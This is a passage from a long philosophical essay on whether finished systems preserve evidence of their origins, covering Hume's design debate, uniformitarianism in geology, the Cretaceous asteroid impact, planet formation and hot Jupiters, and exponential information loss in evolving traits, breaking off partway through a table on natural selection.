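Philo's final remarks on the subject also fit the milder view. *Hume, Atheism, Spontaneous Generation, and the French Enlightenment* describes him as arguing in Part XII that everything is a little like everything else. Even an atheist must therefore concede that the source of order is remotely like a human intellect, though it might be something like a rotting turnip. A resemblance that loose is almost worthless as evidence, but Philo is now discussing how strong the analogy is rather than whether anyone may use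 one. Hume wrote this passage in 1776, shortly before he died.

### Is the universe one of a kind?

Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, separates two objections that Philo combines at 2.24. One is that we cannot infer a cause of some kind unless we have observed others of that kind. Swinburne replies that physicists regularly infer causes of kinds nobody has observed. Moving billiard balls exert pressure on the walls of a container, and a gas exerts similar pressure, so physicists inferred that gases consist of particles like billiard balls but much smaller, though nobody had observed such particles.

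This shows that the form of inference is legitimate, but it can still go wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists also inferred an invisible elastic solid, the aether, to carry light as other solids carry waves. Light behaved so differently from those waves that they had to give the aether one peculiar property after another, and Swinburne says they concluded that the argument for it was very weak. They could discover this because they could keep experimenting with light, just as they could test the particle theory by heating and compressing a gas. Cleanthes has no comparable way to test his inference to a designer.

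The other objection is that we cannot draw conclusions about an object that is the only one of its kind. Swinburne points out that cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe, and anthropologists about the origin of the human race, although we know of only one of each. He adds that everything is unique under some descriptions but not others. The universe is the only universe, but it is also a collection of material bodies in empty space, and so is the solar system.

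He is right that uniqueness alone can't rule out the inference, but the description we choose has to be relevant to how things form. A house, a snowflake and a solar system are all orderly arrangements of matter, yet they form in very different ways. Describing the universe as an orderly arrangement therefore doesn't tell us which of them it resembles in its origin.

The example of cosmology also leaves Philo with an argument, his worry about unknown principles at 2.21, which doesn't depend on there being only one universe. Cosmologists can study a single universe because they apply laws that physicists have tested on many smaller things. Their account of the past is reliable only if those laws held then, and they doubt that known physics describes the very earliest moments.

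Swinburne replies separately to the seeds and eggs by distinguishing order in space, such as books arranged alphabetically on a shelf, from order in time, such as bodies always obeying the law of gravitation. Seeds and eggs produce only order in space, and they can do so only because laws of nature are already in force, so they can't explain the laws. He thinks an agent's free choice could explain them, since he assumes that such a choice is not itself a case of natural law. Even if he is right, this helps only a design argument based on laws. Cleanthes argued from the way parts fit together, and Swinburne grants that Philo's suggestion "makes perfectly good sense" for that kind of order.

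He claims only to have shown that the design argument breaks no rule of inference. Its force depends on the strength of the analogy between human products and the order of nature, which he doesn't try to assess. Philo had said much the same at 2.7.

### The design argument as a comparison of likelihoods

In *The Design Argument*, Sober (2018) analyses design arguments mainly using probability. One version he has discussed relies not on analogy but on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the order we observe would be if a mind produced it than if chance did.

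This version requires no sample of observed worlds, because it doesn't depend on how often worlds have had designers. The walker in the first section could judge whether the gate had been open last night without having watched it.

Cleanthes comes close to this idea in Part III, where he imagines a voice in the clouds that speaks to every nation at the same instant, each in its own language, and gives instructions worthy of a kind and superior being. Nobody has ever heard anything like it, but Cleanthes thinks nobody would hesitate about its cause. He seems right, because wind and thunder would almost never produce intelligible sentences and a speaker easily could, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a speaker is enormous. The demand at 2.24 for past experience of the very same thing is therefore too strict.

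But we can judge the probabilities for the voice because we know a great deal about speakers and about the wind. To do the same for the universe, we would have to know what a mind capable of making one would want to make. If we suppose that it wanted exactly this world and could make it, the observed order becomes certain. But Philo could make it just as certain by supposing a seed that grows into exactly this world. The walker could calculate the ratio for the gate only because she knew how people on the farm used it. Cleanthes likewise needs some independent knowledge of what designers of worlds do, though he doesn't need to have seen other worlds begin.

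A likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses someone has chosen. If the evidence favours design over chance, it may still favour something else over design. In Part VIII, Hume's Philo suggests one such rival by revising an idea from the ancient philosopher Epicurus. A finite number of particles, moving for ever, would pass through every possible arrangement. Most would fall apart at once, but one that could maintain itself would last, and its parts would look as if someone had fitted them together.

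Cleanthes replies with what amounts to a likelihood argument. Such a process might well produce whatever creatures need to survive, but it gives no reason to expect extras such as a second eye, camels for crossing deserts or magnets for finding north. Philo admits that his hypothesis is incomplete, but says that Cleanthes' has problems too. In all our experience, for example, a mind moves matter only through a body. Philo recommends suspending judgement altogether.

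In *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, Oppy discusses how good these rivals were, quoting Sober's earlier complaint that Hume "has no serious alternative explanation" of the order in living things. Oppy more or less grants that Hume never spelled one out, but thinks three were available to him. Present order might come from earlier order, with no first stage. There might be so many worlds that some were bound to be orderly, which was plausible when astronomers following Newton believed in infinitely many stars. Or the order might be due to chance.

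To defend the appeal to chance, Oppy imagines ten billion planets with ten billion people on each. Everyone rolls a 100-sided die once and gets 17. Careful checks find no bias in the dice or cheating, and he thinks the people should conclude that it was probably a fluke. This is hard to accept, because the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 100 multiplied by itself a hundred billion billion times. However good the checks were, it is far more likely that they missed something. The people should conclude that something they don't understand controlled the dice, but they would have no reason yet to say that it was a mind. Similarly, very strong evidence against chance could still leave Cleanthes unable to choose between a designer and one of Philo's unknown principles. Nobody can calculate how probable the world's order would be under a principle that nobody has described, so such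 a principle can't be given a likelihood ratio.

### How far the doubt about unknown principles reaches

Philo's appeal to unknown principles challenges *uniformity*, the assumption that the causes we see at work now also worked in the past. Without limits, this appeal would rule out nearly everything we infer from experience, because every new case differs from earlier ones in some way, if only in its date. If the mere possibility of an unknown principle were enough to block an inference, a doctor couldn't assume that the next patient's blood circulates, and nobody could expect the next stone to fall. Philo doesn't want this, since he says at 2.7 that nobody asks for better evidence about falling stones than we already have.

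A limited version of the argument avoids this result:

Anyone who extends a rule from a finished system to its formation needs some reason to think the differences between the two do not affect the rule. The inference becomes weaker as those differences become larger and less tested.

Such a reason can come from watching similar systems form, from testing the rule under similar changes, or from a theory that explains why the rule holds and when it would fail. We have plenty of reason to expect a stone to fall, because people have dropped stones on many different days and in many places. The other planets and the yearly shift of the stars also give us reason to believe that the earth moves. The orphan had no reason to think that his rule that people must breathe to live also held inside a womb.

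Cleanthes' rule, that things with well-fitted parts come from minds, also fails. He learned it from houses, ships and watches, which people make out of existing materials in a world whose laws are already at work. He hasn't tested it where there are no builders or materials, and perhaps not yet the same laws. So his experience of builders gives little support to the claim that the world had a designer, although this doesn't show that it had none.

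Even the limited version can't guarantee a true conclusion. Babbage's observer has seen 100,000,001 and expects 100,000,002 to follow. His expectation is reasonable, because the rule has held for all hundred million terms he has seen and he is extending it by only one, but it is wrong. The visitor who works backwards takes a far greater risk, because she can have seen at most 2,761 terms under the new rule and she extends it over a hundred million that she has not seen. Cleanthes' position is much more like hers, since, as Philo says at 2.22, people have observed only a very small part of the universe for a very short time.

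## The opposing view: the present is good evidence of the past

Philo doubted that people who had seen so little of the universe could know how it began. Yet geologists have dated and explained many events that happened long before there were people to witness them. Those who think the present is good evidence of the past say geologists succeed because the causes at work today were also at work in the past, and because a past event leaves so many traces that some are likely to survive.

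### The same causes, then and now

Three marble columns from a Roman market stand near the shore at Pozzuoli, outside Naples. Several metres above the floor, each has a band of holes bored by molluscs that live only in seawater, so the ground must have sunk after the Romans built there and later risen again. It must also have moved gently, because the columns are still upright. The Scottish geologist Charles Lyell used a picture of them as the frontispiece of his *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830. He wanted to show that causes still at work, such as slow movements of the ground, could explain even the greatest changes in the rocks, given enough time.

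Lyell thought every science matured by learning this lesson. *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that people first take eclipses, floods and comets for prodigies and later find that they follow fixed laws. Lyell thought that someone who had seen this happen often enough would come to believe in the "undeviating uniformity of secondary causes", meaning natural causes rather than direct acts of God. Philo had drawn the opposite lesson from experience, which was that new situations often reveal new principles.

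In 1965, the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that "uniformity" had come to cover two different claims. *Methodological uniformitarianism* is the principle that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. Anyone who studies the past has to assume this, because if the laws could vary freely, any rock could be reconciled with any history. *Substantive uniformitarianism* is the factual claim, which could be false, that the rates of geological change or the conditions on the earth have stayed the same.

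Days used to be shorter, for example, because friction from the tides slows the earth's rotation. In 1963, the palaeontologist John Wells counted about 400 fine growth lines a year, apparently one for each day, on corals that lived nearly 400 million years ago. A geologist who assumed constant conditions would have expected 365, but one who assumed only constant laws could explain the difference. Astronomers can partly check whether the laws have stayed constant. Light from hydrogen in very distant galaxies left billions of years ago, and after correcting for its stretching on the way to us, they find the same pattern of colours as in light from hydrogen in a laboratory.

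The two claims are easily confused. *Actualism and uniformitarianism* quotes a definition from Arthur Holmes's geology textbook, also from 1965, that treats both "processes and natural laws" as the same in the past as now. Gould accused Lyell of using the principle, which every scientist accepted, to smuggle in the theory. Dresow replies that Lyell's better readers weren't fooled. Lyell's friend Roderick Murchison agreed that the laws of nature were constant, but thought that much more intense causes had acted at intervals. Adam Sedgwick complained in 1831 that Lyell's theory assumed that "no elements have ever been brought together which we ourselves have not seen combined".

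Sedgwick's complaint closely resembles Philo's worry about unknown principles, but Sedgwick was a geologist who did not doubt that laws are constant. T. H. Huxley made a related point in 1869 using the example of a clock. Its pendulum swings steadily, but a clockmaker could make the hammer set off a barrel of gunpowder at irregular intervals. Like Babbage's engine, the clock would follow one rule throughout.

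Inferring the past therefore requires constant laws, but they aren't enough. Volcanoes and asteroids obey the same physics, so someone who knew all of it would still need evidence to tell which had caused a particular disaster.

### Why one event leaves many traces

In 1979, the philosopher David Lewis argued that later facts very commonly overdetermine an event, meaning that several separate sets of those facts would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that it happened. He thought that earlier facts rarely overdetermine an event in the same way, and he called this difference the *asymmetry of overdetermination*.

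Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, uses this asymmetry to defend sciences that study the past. One of her examples is a baseball that breaks a bedroom window. A detective can work out what happened from a few scattered pieces of glass, and a different few would do just as well. Someone who wanted to hide the accident would have to remove each piece separately, along with the ball, whereas catching the ball would have prevented it.

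Predicting the future is harder than inferring the past. An investigator can often trace a house fire to a short circuit, but an electrician who finds a short circuit can't be sure that the house will burn, because there may be nothing nearby to catch fire or a sprinkler may put the fire out.

Cleland attributes the asymmetry to two features of the physical world. Physical systems tend to become more disordered, so broken windows don't reassemble themselves. Waves also spread outwards from their source. When a stone falls into a still pond, a small stretch of the ripples is enough to work out where it landed, but erasing the evidence would require flattening the water all over the pond.

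Taken literally, Lewis's word "enough" is too strong. A prankster could scatter broken glass under an unbroken window. Cleland allows for this, saying that the traces may only make the event very probable. Many weak traces can still add up to strong evidence. Suppose there are ten traces, each twice as probable if an event happened as if it didn't. None is strong evidence alone, but if they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024, which would turn odds of 999 to 1 against the event into roughly even odds. Independence matters because if one prankster could have scattered all ten pieces of glass, finding all ten is not much better evidence than finding one.

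Scientists often go further and infer that several puzzling traces had a single cause. *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland 2011) defends this inference as the normal starting point, because the asymmetry makes it likely that an improbable coincidence among traces came from one event. Sober disagrees, arguing that if British bread prices and the sea level in Venice had both risen for two centuries, nobody would look for a common cause. Cleland answers that two rising quantities are no great coincidence, but that scientists would look for a common cause if the two rose in exact proportion.

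Her answer deals with the bread example, but a real coincidence can also mislead. Palaeontologists used to think that a single, prolonged extinction ended the Permian period about 250 million years ago. Better dating showed that there were two extinctions, around 10 million years apart. Initially assuming a common cause did little harm here because researchers kept collecting evidence that could show the assumption was wrong.

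### The asteroid at the end of the Cretaceous

About 66 million years ago, some 75 to 85 per cent of species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds. Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered many explanations, including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star and an asteroid. Most suspected that nobody would ever find out which was right.

In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay marks the end of the Cretaceous. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested using the metal iridium as a clock. Meteorite dust brings iridium to Earth at a steady rate, so the more slowly the clay built up, the more iridium it should contain.

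The clay contained about ten parts per billion of iridium, compared with about 0.3 in ordinary rock. In their 1980 paper, the Alvarezes and two colleagues reported that iridium rose about 30 times above its usual level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. Luis calculated that this was too much for any known geological process. They had used iridium as a clock by assuming a constant rate, which is uniformity in Gould's substantive sense, and found a moment when the rate was not constant. They could recognise this only because they trusted the laws behind the calculation.

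Iridium is rare in the earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre with the iron when the planet formed. Asteroids often contain much more, and the team proposed that one about ten kilometres across had hit the earth. But volcanoes can also bring up iridium from below the crust, and enormous eruptions took place in India around the same time. The iridium was strong evidence for an asteroid or volcanoes over the other explanations, but it wasn't enough to choose between those two.

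Most geologists accepted the meteorite impact explanation because of quartz grains in the clay. In 1984, researchers reported that the clay contained many grains with intersecting sets of parallel fractures, which only enormous pressure can produce. At the time, geologists had found such grains only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Later fieldwork did not support the claim that violent eruptions could also make them.

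An impact could still have been irrelevant to the extinction. As Cleland points out, the iridium doesn't refute the theory that disease killed the dinosaurs, since an epidemic could have struck shortly before the asteroid did. To connect the impact with the extinction, palaeontologists had to show that many kinds of organism died out suddenly around the time of the impact.

Peter Ward looked for the last ammonites, sea creatures with coiled shells. On the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay, he found none within ten metres of the clay, which suggested that they had disappeared thousands of years before the impact. He then searched a short way up the coast in France and found plenty right up to the clay. Other researchers found that pollen from flowering plants stops at the clay and that large numbers of fern spores replace it. Ferns are among the first plants to return to devastated land,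 as botanists saw after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980.

Geologists also identified a crater of the right age, about 200 kilometres across, under younger rock on the coast of Mexico. It is the most famous piece of evidence, but Cleland argues that it was not the decisive one. A crater is evidence that something large fell in one place, not of the worldwide effects that the iridium and quartz show.

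Together, these traces make it almost certain that an asteroid hit the earth, and very probable that it caused most of the extinctions. Geologists still disagree about how much the Indian eruptions contributed. Evidence that an event happened can be much stronger than evidence of how much it affected what followed.

None of this evidence came from knowing how the earth works now. The clay, like the dent in the wall of the heart, plays no part in the mechanism. A scientist could fully describe today's winds, ocean currents and moving continents without mentioning it.

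### What if the traces are gone?

The philosopher Derek Turner thinks this picture is too optimistic. Bodies rot, rivers wear away rock, and the sea floor sinks back into the earth. Background theories usually help experimenters produce new evidence, but theories about these processes sometimes give palaeontologists good reason to think that the evidence they want no longer exists. Turner adds that nobody can manipulate past events. A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment with one thing changed, but nobody can rerun the end of the Cretaceous without the asteroid.

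Turner gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something palaeontologists would never discover. Cleland replies that Turner confuses traces that have disappeared with traces that are hard to read. In 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues found preserved grains of the pigment melanin in a fossil bird feather. In 2010, two teams used such grains to infer the colour patterns of feathered dinosaurs. Researchers had also inferred that one *Tyrannosaurus* was female, because its leg bone contained what looked like the tissue that female birds use to make eggshells.

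Turner's mistake about the colours shows that a theory about which evidence has vanished can be wrong. Even the marble at the bottom of the bowl might have left a faint scratch on its way down. But Cleland goes too far when she concludes that scientists can never rule out finding decisive evidence for any hypothesis about the past. Her examples are all traces that survived and that someone managed to read, so they can't show how many other questions have no surviving evidence. The asymmetry of overdetermination is a good reason to look for traces of an event, but Cleland accepts that some events may leave none.

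She has a better answer to the point about manipulation. Nobody can repeat the impact, but nuclear tests had already shown what extreme pressure does to quartz. Similarly, archaeologists compare the marks that dogs leave on bones with the marks of primitive tools. Experiments on the same kinds of process can therefore show what a past event would have left behind.

Being unable to follow up a surprising result is still a serious handicap, as one of Cleland's own examples shows. In 1976, two Viking spacecraft tested Martian soil for microbes by feeding it a radioactive nutrient solution. The soil gave off radioactive gas, as soil with living microbes would, and it stopped doing so after heating. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas. Nobody had expected this combination, and the scientists couldn't send the landers new experiments to explain it. They argued about the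 results for decades.

Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, accepts that much of geology fits Cleland's description, but thinks she views prediction too narrowly and gives it too small a role. One of their disputes concerns the theory that ice once covered the whole earth. Some geologists predicted that such an ice age would have stopped new sediment from forming, but researchers in Oman found layers of sediment among the glacial debris. Turner cites this as a rare case of a theory about the past failing a test. Cleland replies that geologists didn't abandon the theory, because the prediction depended on many uncertain assumptions about the climate.

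She is right that one failed prediction need not refute a hypothesis. But if finding a trace supports the hypothesis, failing to find it after a proper search must count against the hypothesis at least a little. Suppose geologists had a 20 per cent chance of finding a suitable crater if the asteroid hit, and a 0.1 per cent chance if it didn't. Finding the crater would then favour the impact by a ratio of 200. Not finding it would count against the impact by a ratio of only about 1.25, because the crater could easily have been on a part of the sea floor that has since disappeared.

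A trace can also lose its value as evidence when scientists learn what else can produce it. In 1996, NASA researchers reported possible signs of ancient life in a meteorite from Mars. Their best evidence was a set of tiny, very pure magnetic crystals. Some bacteria on Earth make crystals like these, and nobody knew of another process that did. Chemists later made similar crystals by heating an iron-rich mineral, and most scientists now doubt that the meteorite contains signs of life.

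### A world made to look old

In 1857, the English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse published *Omphalos* (Greek for "navel"), in which he tried to reconcile geology with his belief that God had created the world only a few thousand years ago. He proposed that God's act of creation could have produced every trace of a past that never happened.

Gosse argued that life moves in a circle. A hen comes from an egg, and the egg comes from a hen. Wherever God started the circle, the new creature would have the marks of earlier stages that had never happened. A newly created tree would have rings, and Adam would have had a navel. Gosse extended this to the whole earth, which he thought God had created with fossils of animals that had never lived.

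Maimonides' orphan should have suspected from his navel that he had been in a womb, but if Gosse is right, a man who had never been in a womb would be just as likely to have a navel. No trace can count against Gosse's hypothesis or against Russell's five-minute-old world, so traces can't prove that there was a past. A person who infers an asteroid impact from iridium in clay must already assume that the clay formed naturally.

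Gosse's argument doesn't show that traces are useless for choosing between ordinary histories. He said geologists could carry on exactly as before. On his view, they would be finding out which past the world had been made to resemble, and the quartz would still favour an asteroid over volcanoes.

The hypothesis also gets all its predictions from the one it is meant to replace. To predict which minerals God would have put in the clay, Gosse would first have had to work out what a real asteroid would have left there. If he had said only that the world was young, he would have had no reason to expect iridium at the same level in the rocks in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand.

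Gosse's argument about circles works much better for hens than for fossils. A hen needs organs that normally take time to grow, but the earth would work without the skeletons of extinct reptiles in its cliffs. His friend Charles Kingsley, a clergyman and novelist, told him he couldn't believe that God had written "one enormous and superfluous lie" on the rocks.

### What the planets' orbits revealed

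The Solar System is a harder test than a layer of clay, because astronomers tried to infer how it formed from the way it works now. All eight planets orbit the Sun in the same direction, and their orbits are tilted within about 7 degrees of Earth's. If the other seven orbits had been tilted at random, each would have had about a 1 in 270 chance of lying so close to Earth's and running the same way. The chance of all seven doing so would be about 1 in 100 million billion.

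Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 concluded that the planets must have formed together from a rotating disc of material. In the modern version, a slowly turning cloud of gas and dust contracts under its own gravity and spins faster, like a skater pulling in her arms. The spin keeps material from falling straight to the centre, while collisions cancel out movement up and down. The cloud therefore flattens into a disc, and the planets that form in it orbit in roughly the same plane and direction.

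But flat orbits are strong evidence for a disc only if the alternative is a process that would have tilted the orbits at random. The Sun takes almost a month to turn once, and early in the twentieth century many astronomers thought a contracting cloud would have left it spinning much faster. They preferred the theory of the geologist Thomas Chamberlin and the astronomer Forest Moulton, who suggested that a passing star had pulled the planets' material out of the Sun. Most of that material would have followed the star's path, so this theory also predicted planets in one plane, moving in one direction. The orbits gave little reason to choose between the two theories.

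Physics did more to settle how the planets formed. In 1939, Lyman Spitzer calculated that hot gas pulled from the Sun would scatter before it could form planets. Astronomers also came to understand how magnetic fields slow the spin of young stars, which removed the main objection to the theory that the planets formed from a disc around the Sun.

Astronomers then saw the discs themselves. In 2014, the ALMA telescope in Chile produced a detailed image of HL Tauri, a star no more than about a million years old, surrounded by a flat disc of dust with bright rings and dark gaps. In 2018, astronomers published images of a young planet inside a gap in the disc around another star, PDS 70. These images gave astronomers some of the experience of the origin of worlds that Philo had demanded, though only for planets.

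Kant and Laplace were therefore right about the disc but wrong about much of the process. Laplace thought that the Sun's shrinking atmosphere had shed rings, each of which gathered into a planet. Later physicists found serious problems with this explanation, and the present orbits could have arisen without it. The orbits were good evidence of the early system's shape, but not of how the planets formed.

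### Giant planets in the wrong place

The four planets nearest the Sun are small and rocky, and the four beyond them are giants. By the early 1990s, astronomers had a good explanation for this. Near a young star it is too hot for ice, so there is little solid material to build with. Further out, ice lets a planet grow a core of perhaps ten times Earth's mass, which is heavy enough to pull in a thick layer of gas before the disc disappears. On this theory, giant planets should form far from their stars and take years to complete an orbit, like Jupiter, which takes almost twelve.

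In October 1995, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced a planet around the star 51 Pegasi. Its mass is at least about half of Jupiter's, but it orbits in just over four days, at about one-seventh of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Astronomers have since found hundreds of similar planets, which they call *hot Jupiters*.

Known physics could explain giant planets very close to their stars. In 1980, Peter Goldreich and Scott Tremaine calculated that the gas in a disc could substantially change the orbit of a planet like Jupiter within a few thousand years. Otto Struve had suggested in 1952 that astronomers should look for giant planets very close to other stars. But few people expected to find one, because the Solar System has no such planet and astronomers misjudged how much the known physics mattered.

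Astronomers had been trying to learn how planets form everywhere from one system, the Sun's. A single system can contain excellent evidence of its own past, but it can't show what might have formed from a heavier disc or with the planets arranged differently. Hot Jupiters turned out to be uncommon, orbiting roughly one in a hundred Sun-like stars or fewer. Planets between the Earth and Neptune in size are very common around other stars, but the Sun has none.

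The discovery also made astronomers less willing to assume that our own planets formed where they are now. There was already some evidence that they had not. Pluto goes around the Sun twice for every three orbits of Neptune, and its orbit is unusually elongated and tilted. In 1993, Renu Malhotra showed that Neptune could have drawn Pluto into this pattern and stretched its orbit if Neptune had slowly moved outwards. Astronomers had known about Pluto's strange orbit for decades, but had lacked a theory that let them treat it as evidence of Neptune's past movement.

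The plane and direction of the planets' orbits are a better guide to the past than their distances from the Sun. A planet can move a long way inwards or outwards through a disc without leaving the disc's plane, so its present distance may be very different from its original one. The plane isn't a perfect record either, because some hot Jupiters have orbits steeply tilted to their star's equator, and a few orbit in the opposite direction to their star's spin, although astronomers think that they too formed in discs.

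Rebekah Dawson and John Asher Johnson's 2018 review, *Origins of Hot Jupiters*, compares three explanations for these planets. The planets might have formed where they are, or moved inwards through the disc. Or the gravity of another planet or star might have forced them onto very long, narrow orbits, which tides raised by their own star then made smaller and rounder. Dawson and Johnson find that no single explanation fits all the evidence, but that two together plausibly could. It is often difficult to tell which explanation applies to an individual planet. If tides have had enough time to make its orbit circular, the shape of the orbit no longer shows whether it was ever long and narrow.

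## The conditional view: it depends on what formation preserves

On the conditional view, how much a finished system can show about its formation depends on the system and the question, because in most systems formation preserves some differences between possible pasts and erases others. For example, tides can erase the evidence in the shape of a hot Jupiter's orbit, while the orbit's tilt may still show something of how the planet got there.

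An observer can find out what a process preserves by listing the histories a system might have had and working out how probable each history makes every possible finished state. The observer can tell two histories apart only if they give different probabilities to some finished state. If their probabilities match for every finished state, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, whatever the observer finds.

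The marble at the bottom of the bowl is the simplest case, since the ratio between any two of its possible starting points is 1. Its roll to the bottom is a *many-to-one process*, in which different histories end in the same finished state. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame physicists explore how well we can know the past* gives the example of a sugar cube in a cup of water. Once the cube has dissolved, you can't tell its original shape from the sweet water.

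If two bowls sit side by side, a marble's resting place shows which bowl it rolled into, but not where on the rim it started. Similarly, the sweetness of sugar water is good evidence of how much sugar went in. Training a neural network with only two weights can also preserve one fact about its starting weights and erase another.

In 1814, Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could therefore calculate the whole past and future. Sober and Steel point out that calculating the past requires laws that are both fixed and one-to-one, so that no two pasts lead to the same present. Strong evidence about the past doesn't require fixed laws. Chance may partly decide whether someone shuts the farm gate, but finding it open in the morning is still strong evidence about the night before.

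Newton's laws are one-to-one if we apply them to every particle. As the marble rolled, friction slightly warmed the bowl along its path, but only Laplace's intellect could work back from the motions of the molecules to the starting point. A process can therefore be one-to-one in full detail but many-to-one in everything people can measure. Better instruments sometimes recover information that seemed lost, as when palaeontologists found pigment grains in fossil feathers.

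### A trait that flips

A short calculation shows how evidence fades in cases between the marble and a perfect record. Suppose a lineage of snails has shells that coil either left or right, and switches from left to right and from right to left at the same rate, *u*. If the snails coil right today, how strongly does that favour the hypothesis that they coiled right a time *t* ago?

Imagine that chance works by tossing a fair coin at random moments, at a rate of 2*u*, and setting the direction by the result. Half of the tosses leave the direction as it was and half reverse it, so reversals happen at rate *u*, just as before. The probability that no toss has happened by time *t* is e^(−2ut), where e is about 2.718. If there has been no toss, the shells coil as they did at the start. If there has been at least one, the latest toss fixed the direction, and it matches the start half the time.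 Therefore:

> probability that the trait is as it began = e^(−2ut) + ½(1 − e^(−2ut)) = ½(1 + e^(−2ut))
>
> probability that it is different = ½(1 − e^(−2ut))

Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for "it began as it is now":

> (1 + e^(−2ut)) / (1 − e^(−2ut))

The product *ut* is the average number of flips over the whole period. The last column of the table gives the average information that the present state provides about the starting state, if the two starting states were equally likely. A perfect record would provide 1 bit.

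| Average number of flips (*ut*) | Probability that the trait is as it began | Likelihood ratio | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 10.0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 1.005 | 0.000004 |

The ratio falls below 8, Royall's boundary for strong evidence, when the average number of flips reaches about one-eighth. When the average is one, the snails' present shells are very weak evidence of their ancestors' shells.

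Many other processes lose information in a similar way. *Patterns that persist* (2021) describes random processes in which the present state fixes the recent past almost exactly, but provides no information about the distant past. Sober and Steel prove a general result, the *exponential information loss theorem*, for any system with a finite number of states that meets two conditions:

- The system's next state depends only on its present state, and not on how it got there.
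- Within some fixed number of steps, the system can get from any state to any other, with a probability that never falls below some fixed minimum above zero.

In such a system, the upper limit on how much information the present provides about the past shrinks exponentially towards zero as the time between them grows. This holds even if the rates of change vary, as they often do in evolution.

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) notes that information can settle at a constant level, and so last for ever, if some of a system's states are inaccessible from others or if the system goes round in a cycle. A marble that can't leave its bowl is always evidence of which bowl it fell into. If someone flips a light switch exactly once every night, anyone who sees the light and knows how many nights have passed can work out whether it was on at the start. But a single change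 can also erase everything. If someone sets the switch by tossing a coin each night, its position in the morning is no evidence of its position the day before.

### A hundred descendants of one ancestor

Cleland's argument that events leave many traces suggests a way to recover some of what each trace loses. Suppose that one ancestor gave rise to 100 separate lineages, each of which has flipped once on average since then. Today, 57 of them show state 1 and 43 show state 0. Each lineage in state 1 multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of an ancestor in state 1 by 1.313, and each lineage in state 0 divides it by the same number. The 43 lineages in state 0 cancel 43 of the others, leaving 14:

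> 1.313^14 ≈ 45

Together, a hundred traces that are each nearly worthless provide strong evidence. We should expect a count of about 57 if the ancestor was in state 1, so the result isn't a lucky one. But about 7 per cent of the time, chance would put most of the 100 lineages in the state that the ancestor was not in.

The number of traces needed grows very quickly. If each lineage had flipped three times on average, it would take about 310,000 traces for a typical result to reach the same ratio of 45. More traces can make up for lost information only if enough of them exist.

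Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the lineages are independent once we fix the ancestor's state. Sober and Barrett (1992), in *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference*, explain this independence with an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Two actors each fall ill about one day in a hundred, nearly always on the same days, because they eat together and the food is sometimes bad. On days when the food is bad, one actor's illness doesn't make the other's any more likely.

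They add that working out whether the food was bad on a particular day differs from working out whether the actors eat together at all. The calculation with 100 lineages has the same limit, because it assumes that the lineages share an ancestor and infers only that ancestor's state.

### When the lineages are not independent

Now suppose instead that the ancestor's descendants remained a single lineage for half the time and then split into 100. Each lineage has still flipped once on average since the ancestor, but all 100 share any flips from the first half.

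If the lineage was in state 1 when it split, we should expect about 68 of its 100 descendants to show state 1 today and 32 to show state 0. Someone who thought the descendants had been separate from the beginning would calculate a ratio of 1.313^36, or about 18,000, in favour of an ancestor in state 1, but the correct ratio is 2.16.

The 100 lineages make it almost certain that the original lineage was in state 1 when it split. But before the split there was only one lineage, which flipped 0.5 times on average, and the formula gives a ratio of only 2.16 over that period. A million descendants wouldn't raise that ratio, because they could only make us more certain of the state at the split.

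This is an example of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the starting state affects the present only through an intermediate state, the present can't contain more information about the start than the intermediate state did. Later changes can preserve or destroy that information, but they can't add to it. A photocopy of a blurred photograph may keep all the detail that is left, but it can't restore what the blur removed.

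Even under the theorem, we can sometimes know more about ancient events than recent ones. Sober and Steel describe a family tree in which a recent ancestor has two living descendants and a much older one has a hundred. The hundred may provide more information about the older ancestor than about the recent one, because most of them descend only from the older one. A fossil can also preserve information that living descendants have lost. But it may come from an extinct relative rather than an ancestor, it usually preserves only hard parts, and it too decays.

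Regular branching can keep up with the loss of information if it happens often enough. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how often for a trait that flips at the same rate in both directions, in lineages that each split in two at regular intervals. The living descendants keep providing information about the original ancestor, however long ago it lived, only if the trait flips fewer than about 0.17 times on average between splits.

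For a trait with two states and equal rates, separate lineages provide more information about their ancestor than lineages with a shared history. But Sober and Steel report a surprising exception for some traits with five or more states. At certain rates of change, a large tree that keeps splitting in two provides more information about its ancestor than the same number of lineages that all separated at the start.

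### Why natural selection can hide the past

Sober and Steel also ask which evolutionary processes destroy information fastest. They model a population of fixed size in which every individual has either trait A or trait B. At each step, one individual produces a copy of itself and one dies. Without mutation, one of the traits eventually disappears for good.

Suppose that all 100 members of a population now have trait A, and we want to know whether 95 members or only 5 had it at some time in the distant past. If A makes no difference to survival or reproduction, it spreads or disappears by chance alone, which biologists call *drift*. The probability that A spreads to every member then equals the share of the population that starts with it, which is 95 per cent in one case and 5 per cent in the other. The present state is therefore 19 times as probable if 95 members had A as it is if 5 did.

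Selection greatly changes this figure. The table gives the results of Sober and Steel's formulas for the same population after unlimited time without mutation. In the two rows where selection consistently favours one trait, individuals with the worse trait have nine-tenths the reproductive success of the others. In the rows where selection favours the more common or the rarer trait, reproductive success is proportional to how common or how rare the trait is.

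| How selection acts | Ratio in favour of 95 over 5 |
|---|---|
| It favours the commoner trait | More than 10^23 |
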